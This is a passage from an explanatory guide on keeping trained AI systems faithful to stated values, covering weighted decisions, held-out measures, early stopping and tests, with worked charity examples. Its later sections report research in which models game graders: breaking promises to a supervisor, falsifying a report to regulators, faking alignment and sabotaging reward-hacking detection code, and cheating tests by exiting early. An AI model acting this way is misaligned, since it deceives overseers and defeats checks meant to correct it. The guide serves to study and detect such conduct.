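adjusted probability = *w* × *q* / (*w* × *q* + 1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the model's probability of pneumonia and *w* is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. With weights of 99:1, a true probability of 1% becomes 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.99), or 50%, and 5% becomes 4.95 / (4.95 + 0.95), or 84%. If doctors act whenever the adjusted figure exceeds 50%, they will follow up every patient whose true probability is above 1%. For more than two outcomes, the engineers multiply each probability by its weight, then divide each result by the sum of the results.

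| Model's probability | Adjusted with 99:1 | Adjusted with 19:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% |
| 5% | 84% | 50% |
| 20% | 96% | 83% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The table also helps explain why weighted training did worse. A loss function determines both what a model outputs, given what it has learned, and how much the loss falls when it learns more. With 99:1 weights, the best output for a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia is 96%, and for one with an 80% chance it is 99.7%. Those outputs are so similar that learning to tell the two patients apart reduces the loss only slightly.

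Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and the model could learn to divide the group into two equal parts, one with a 20% chance of pneumonia and the other with an 80% chance. That would cut the ordinary loss for the group by 28% but the weighted loss by only 15%. At the extreme, if only missed cases counted, a model could predict pneumonia for everybody and have nothing left to learn. Autor and colleagues note that the weighted loss can reward learning more strongly when probabilities are very low or very high, so weighted training might still do better on some tasks where learning is easy at first.

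The evidence covers only classifiers. In several tasks, final decisions improved little or not at all, because a more accurate probability often leads to the same decision. Earlier research by three of the four economists, on models that only had to detect pneumonia, found the same effect, but it was too small to matter much in practice. An engineer should therefore try both approaches on the task at hand. Even if both perform equally well, the adjustment has a practical advantage, because a hospital that decides a missed case is 19 times as bad can change one number in the formula and keep the same model.

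Adjusting a model can't correct for wrong labels. If a model predicts the cost of patients' care, no reweighting of its errors will show who is ill. The X-ray collection has a similar problem, because its creators generated the disease labels automatically.

### Adjusting a language model's answers

A chatbot's answer isn't a probability that a formula can correct, but developers can change how a system selects answers from a finished model. In the method of Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, the model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score:

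score = helpfulness − *λ* × harm

The developer sets a limit on average harm and uses a small set of prompts to find the *λ* that just meets it. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this *λ* was 0.6. With *λ* at zero, the selected answers were highly harmful. Raising it from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful with little further reduction in harm. If the developer changes the limit, it has to find a new *λ* but doesn't have to retrain the model.

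The version trained with Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, but training can teach it to write better ones.

### Choosing weights and limits openly

Chittepu and colleagues call *λ* a shadow price, the amount of helpfulness the system will give up to avoid one more unit of harm. They plot average helpfulness and average harm for a range of values of *λ*. Any organisation can draw such a graph before it commits to a limit, but it needs a separate measure of each value. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the helpfulness and harmlessness of the answers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for models trained to judge each quality. Its ratings of the selected answers barely changed with *λ*, so a team that relied on it might conclude that the choice of limit didn't matter.

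People who aren't engineers need the trade-offs expressed in units they recognise. Suppose the housing charity's assistant gets 10,000 questions a month, of which 1,000 are about eviction.

| Version | Calls to the phone line | Wrong answers about eviction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 40 |
| B | 2,800 | 140 |
| C | 500 | 300 |

The engineers can produce this table, but the charity's trustees should choose from it. They should first hear from tenants, who may lose their homes after a wrong answer, and from the staff who take the calls. The charity should then publish the minimum level, the reason for it, the names of those who approved it and a review date. If the charity uses weights instead, it can put the question just as plainly, for example by asking how many extra calls are worth taking to prevent one wrong answer about eviction.

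Moving from version C to version B adds about 14 calls for each wrong answer prevented, and moving from B to A adds 12. Trustees who think the first move is worthwhile should therefore also want the second, unless the phone line can't handle the extra calls. If it can handle only 3,000 calls a month, version B is the best they can offer for now, and the 85% minimum reflects staffing more than any view about how often it is acceptable to misinform a tenant. The trustees should say so, and raise the minimum when they can afford to hire more people.

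## Testing whether the trained system serves the stated value

The housing charity's trustees could set a minimum level only because somebody had measured how often each version answered eviction questions correctly. The training score can't replace that measurement, because training raises the score whether or not tenants get better advice. A team therefore needs checks that don't depend on the score. Five are worth running, quickest first: a held-out measure of the value, tests written from the specification, use by experts, a long comparison with people who keep the old system, and reports from the people affected.

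### A held-out measure and where to stop

A held-out measure tracks how well the system serves the stated value, and the team never uses it in training or to choose between versions. The charity could use housing advisers' judgements of whether answers about eviction are correct. Advisers are far too slow to score every answer in training, but they can mark 400 answers now and then. Suppose the engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every 200 training steps. They then plot the automatic grader's score and the advisers' marks against the training step on one graph. Some invented results show what to look for.

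| Training step | Proxy: grader's average score | Answers that advisers marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 200 | 0.62 | 78% |
| 400 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 600 | 0.77 | 87% |
| 800 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 82% |
| 1,200 | 0.89 | 76% |

The grader's score and the share of correct answers rise together until step 600. After that, the score gains another 0.12 while the share of correct answers falls by 11 points, so the engineers should go back to the checkpoint from step 600. If they had looked only at the grader's score, they would have kept training.

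With 400 answers, each percentage has a margin of error of three to four points, so the engineers can't reliably tell from the advisers' marks whether step 600 is better than its neighbours. Rather than stop at the first small dip, they would be safer to train well past the apparent peak, confirm that the decline is real, and then return to the best checkpoint.

Once the charity has used these marks to pick a checkpoint, they no longer count as held-out, and the chosen checkpoint's score is probably a little too high. If three checkpoints were all truly 85% correct, the highest of their scores would be about 1.5 points too high on average. The charity should reserve another 400 questions, ask the advisers to mark only the chosen checkpoint's answers to them, and publish that result.

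A measure that wasn't used in training can reveal that a proxy no longer tracks the stated value. It will miss anything the people marking the answers don't check, such as whether a frightened tenant can follow a correct answer. It will also fail if it has the same flaw as the proxy. For example, if a model is trained to predict patients' costs, testing it against another year's costs won't show whether cost was the wrong thing to predict.

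### Stopping early when the true value is unknown

Sometimes a team can't measure the value during training. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a team should stop training. They first ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate both the proxy reward and the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

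They explain this with geometry. Any way of behaving can be described by how often the system takes each action in each situation. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and all the possible points form a solid shape with flat faces. Each reward is a direction in this space. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, moving in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. Eventually the system reaches a face and has to move along it, which can still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

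Their rule requires the team to name the largest angle, *θ*, that it believes could separate the two rewards. It then stops as soon as:

gain in proxy reward / change in behaviour < sin *θ* × size of the proxy reward

Suppose the proxy has a size of 1, and four successive stretches of training each change behaviour by one unit, adding 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.15 to the proxy reward. If the true reward could lie up to 30° from the proxy (*θ* = 30°), the team should stop after the second stretch, because the third gains less than the sine of 30°, which is 0.5. A stretch that gains less than 0.5 per unit moves behaviour in a direction more than 60° from the proxy. If the true reward lies 30° to the other side of the proxy, that direction is more than 90° from the true reward, so the stretch lowers it. With a better proxy and a *θ* of 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and the team can continue through the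 third stretch.

The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment. However, it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise, and this lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

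The guarantee also depends on *θ* being large enough. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the team thought, the result can be as bad as having no rule. The rule also assumes that each stretch of training gains less proxy reward per unit of change than the one before. If that is false, the team may stop at a poor point, but it still avoids the decline in true reward. The method also requires the frequencies of actions, which are hard to estimate in a large system, and nobody could list them all for a chatbot. The best way to estimate *θ*, where it is possible, is to have experts judge the true value of some behaviour, so the rule reduces the need for a held-out measure but rarely removes it.

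### Tests written from the specification

For the next check, the team writes test questions for each line of its specification. The charity might test whether its assistant admits that it doesn't know a council's local rules. These tests are easy to repeat on every version, and they catch specific lapses that an average score would hide. But they miss problems nobody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

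A test can also exist but have little influence on whether a model is released. At the time of that launch, OpenAI was testing its models for hallucination and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a release. A team can avoid both problems by listing every line of the specification next to its tests, marking the lines that have none, and deciding in advance which failures will stop a launch.

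Audits by Zhang and colleagues (2025) and Guo and Wolfe (2026) suggest that OpenAI's models usually follow the company's specification on everyday requests but do worse when its principles conflict. These results provide little evidence of how well other companies' models follow their own documents.

A model may do well on the subjects it trained on without having learned the value behind them, so testers should keep some subjects out of training, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they rewarded beneficial traits. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce Jagadeesh and colleagues' gains on unfamiliar subjects, using open models and new training tasks because OpenAI's originals were not public. The result held for GPT-OSS-20B, which also became more robust to prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad persona, but the gains were much weaker on other models. They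 suspect that their data weren't good enough for newer models and that those models had less room to improve. A team that changes its underlying model should therefore repeat the tests, even if it keeps the same training data.

### Experts who can stop a launch

Experts who use a system for a few days can notice a fault before anyone can name it. For instance, some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about GPT-4o's tone and style, but they had no power to stop the launch. The company has since said it may let volunteers try some versions before release.

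Testers can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 50, a tester who holds 50 conversations has a 64% chance of seeing it. If it appears in one in 1,000, the chance is 5%, and twenty testers holding 50 conversations each would have a 63% chance between them. Holding more conversations won't reveal a model that treats only vulnerable users badly, as the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment did, unless some testers play those users, so some should. Advisers also know the subject too well to be misled in the ways a tenant might be, so the charity should have a few tenants test the assistant alongside them.

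### A long comparison with an unchanged group

The first three checks examine answers, but the charity wants tenants to keep their homes. To find out whether the assistant helps them do so, the charity can randomly give some tenants the new version and the others the old one. A comparison lasting months can catch slow effects and effects that reverse, such as the drop in watch time after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

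Real outcomes take a long time to measure. Suppose that 8% of tenants who ask about eviction lose their home within six months, and the charity hopes to cut this to 6%. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 2,600 tenants in each group to detect that difference. If 1,000 tenants ask about eviction each month and half of them keep the old assistant, recruiting enough people takes a little over five months. If only a tenth keep it, recruitment takes more than fourteen months. Either way, the charity must then wait six months for the last outcomes. It should agree beforehand how large a difference would justify ending the comparison early, because one group may be getting worse advice.

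The comparison misses any effect that reaches both groups. If landlords learn what the new assistant tells tenants and change their letters, tenants in both groups get the new letters. The average outcome can also improve while a small group, such as tenants who write in a second language, does worse. The charity should decide which groups to examine before it sees the results, because a search through dozens will turn up some differences by chance.

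### Reports from the people affected

Users find faults that no test covered, partly because they use a system in ways its developer didn't plan for. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. A test suite from the previous year would have given that use too little weight.

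Complaints are poor evidence of how common a fault is, and some faults produce none. Patients who missed out on extra care because of a cost model could not have complained about it, because they never saw their scores. Only an audit of the label revealed the problem. Similarly, a tenant who moves out after wrong advice may never learn that it was wrong. The charity could phone a random sample of people a month after they used the assistant, including some who gave up halfway through, and ask what they did next and how it turned out.

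### Has the model taken up the value?

A system can pass all of these checks and still have learned something other than the value. If a grader rewards honesty throughout training, a model that has learned to be honest will give the same answers as one that has learned to work out what the grader rewards. The two may behave differently once the grader makes a mistake or is no longer there. Researchers call the second model's disposition reward-seeking.

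Asking the model about its motives doesn't settle the matter, because a reward-seeker would give whatever answer it expected to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched whether their behaviour changed too. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proceeded in four steps:

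1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The choice might be between double and single quotation marks, which work equally well.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbed the claims as background knowledge.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
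4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code.

The measure of reward-seeking is:

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents have to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because a model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The researchers also tried stating the preferences in the prompt, but some models then recognised that they were being tested, and one chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward that.

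To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify which was which. This mostly worked, though the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They then examined four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. This growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little.

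The researchers repeated the experiment using honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The new documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
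|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks very honest in one column and very dishonest in the other, and the columns differ only in what it believed about the grader and the company's leaders. In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, it recalled that the leaders count any broken promise as a failure, then reasoned that the grader only runs unit tests, and broke the promise. A second task, which tempted models to falsify a report to regulators, produced the same pattern.

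These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. The effect also may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so nobody yet knows which difference explains the conflicting results.

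### Why varied training may not help

Training on more varied examples, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, works when that lesson fails on some of the examples. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker doesn't fail on any, because it does what each grader rewards.

Training on more kinds of task might even make the system more likely to learn the general strategy of working out what the grader checks. If a team runs 1,000 rounds of training on one kind of task, a habit that suits the task, such as always checking a date, can be rewarded 1,000 times, and so can the general strategy. If the team spreads those rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such habit can be rewarded only 10 times, but the general strategy can still be rewarded 1,000 times.

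*Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model of this competition, reaches the same hypothesis. In its model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still win if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

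This argument applies to variety in tasks that a grader scores. It is weaker for examples and documents that explain a value, because a model learns from those by imitation, without a grader. Narrow training data has well-known problems of its own, so the argument doesn't mean that developers should use it.

### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat its grader may start to misbehave in other ways, as Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.). The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked.

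The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it got worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

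Three remedies helped. The most direct was to prevent cheating by closing the loopholes or penalising their use. Another was to make the safety training more varied, covering more than chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheats, but it is no longer disobeying, and most of the spread to other misconduct disappears. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, citing later research in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways.

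Højmark and colleagues found a related link when they tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A reward that a model can cheat is therefore a problem even if the cheating does little damage. If the computer shop's assistant gave Answer C, which met every item of the rubric but steered customers to the more expensive laptop, the shop would have reason to check how the assistant behaves elsewhere.

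### Who looks after the objective

Checks achieve little unless somebody has to act on them. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues recommend appointing a steward for all of an organisation's algorithms. The steward should be a senior executive because the systems affect the whole organisation. They arrange repeated audits, keep the inventory of systems up to date and work with a committee that includes people from affected groups. The inventory should cover simple scoring rules as well as machine learning. Staff may not think of a score they use every day as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest interviewing them about their decisions and searching databases for words like "risk" and "score".

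Each objective also needs an owner and a record of why the organisation chose it. Without one, new staff can easily mistake the proxy for the goal, as CarCorp's analysts did with credit scores. The charity's record could fit on one page:

| Entry | What the charity writes |
|---|---|
| Stated value | Quick answers that tenants can rely on |
| Training objective | An automatic grader's score for correctness and clarity |
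| Reason for choosing it | Advisers can't mark every answer in training, and the grader agreed with them on 360 answers out of 400 |
| Alternative rejected | Thumbs-up ratings, because tenants can rarely tell whether an answer about eviction law is right |
| Known gap | The score ignores whether tenants understand the answer and act on it |
| Held-out measure | Advisers' marks on 400 unused questions, with a minimum of 85% correct |
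| Owner | The director of services |
| Next review | 1 June, or earlier if the law, the model or the way tenants use it changes |

The last entry needs more than a review date, because the system's use or the law can change before the next scheduled review. ChatGPT's users started turning to it for personal advice, for example, and a new eviction law could immediately make a good rubric wrong.

The charity should also decide, before it is considering a launch, when judgement can override test results. A sensible rule would let the owner or a named expert stop a version that has passed every test, but let nobody launch one that has missed a minimum, because people under pressure to launch will usually find a reason to discount a failed test.

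If vetoes have no limits, one cautious person could block every improvement. The charity could let each veto last two weeks, during which the team has to investigate the objection. If an adviser feels that the assistant has become too reassuring, for example, the team could take 200 questions from tenants with weak cases and ask other advisers to compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. If the result is unclear, the owner decides and writes down why. If it confirms the objection, the team adds the 200 questions to the launch tests and runs them on every later version.
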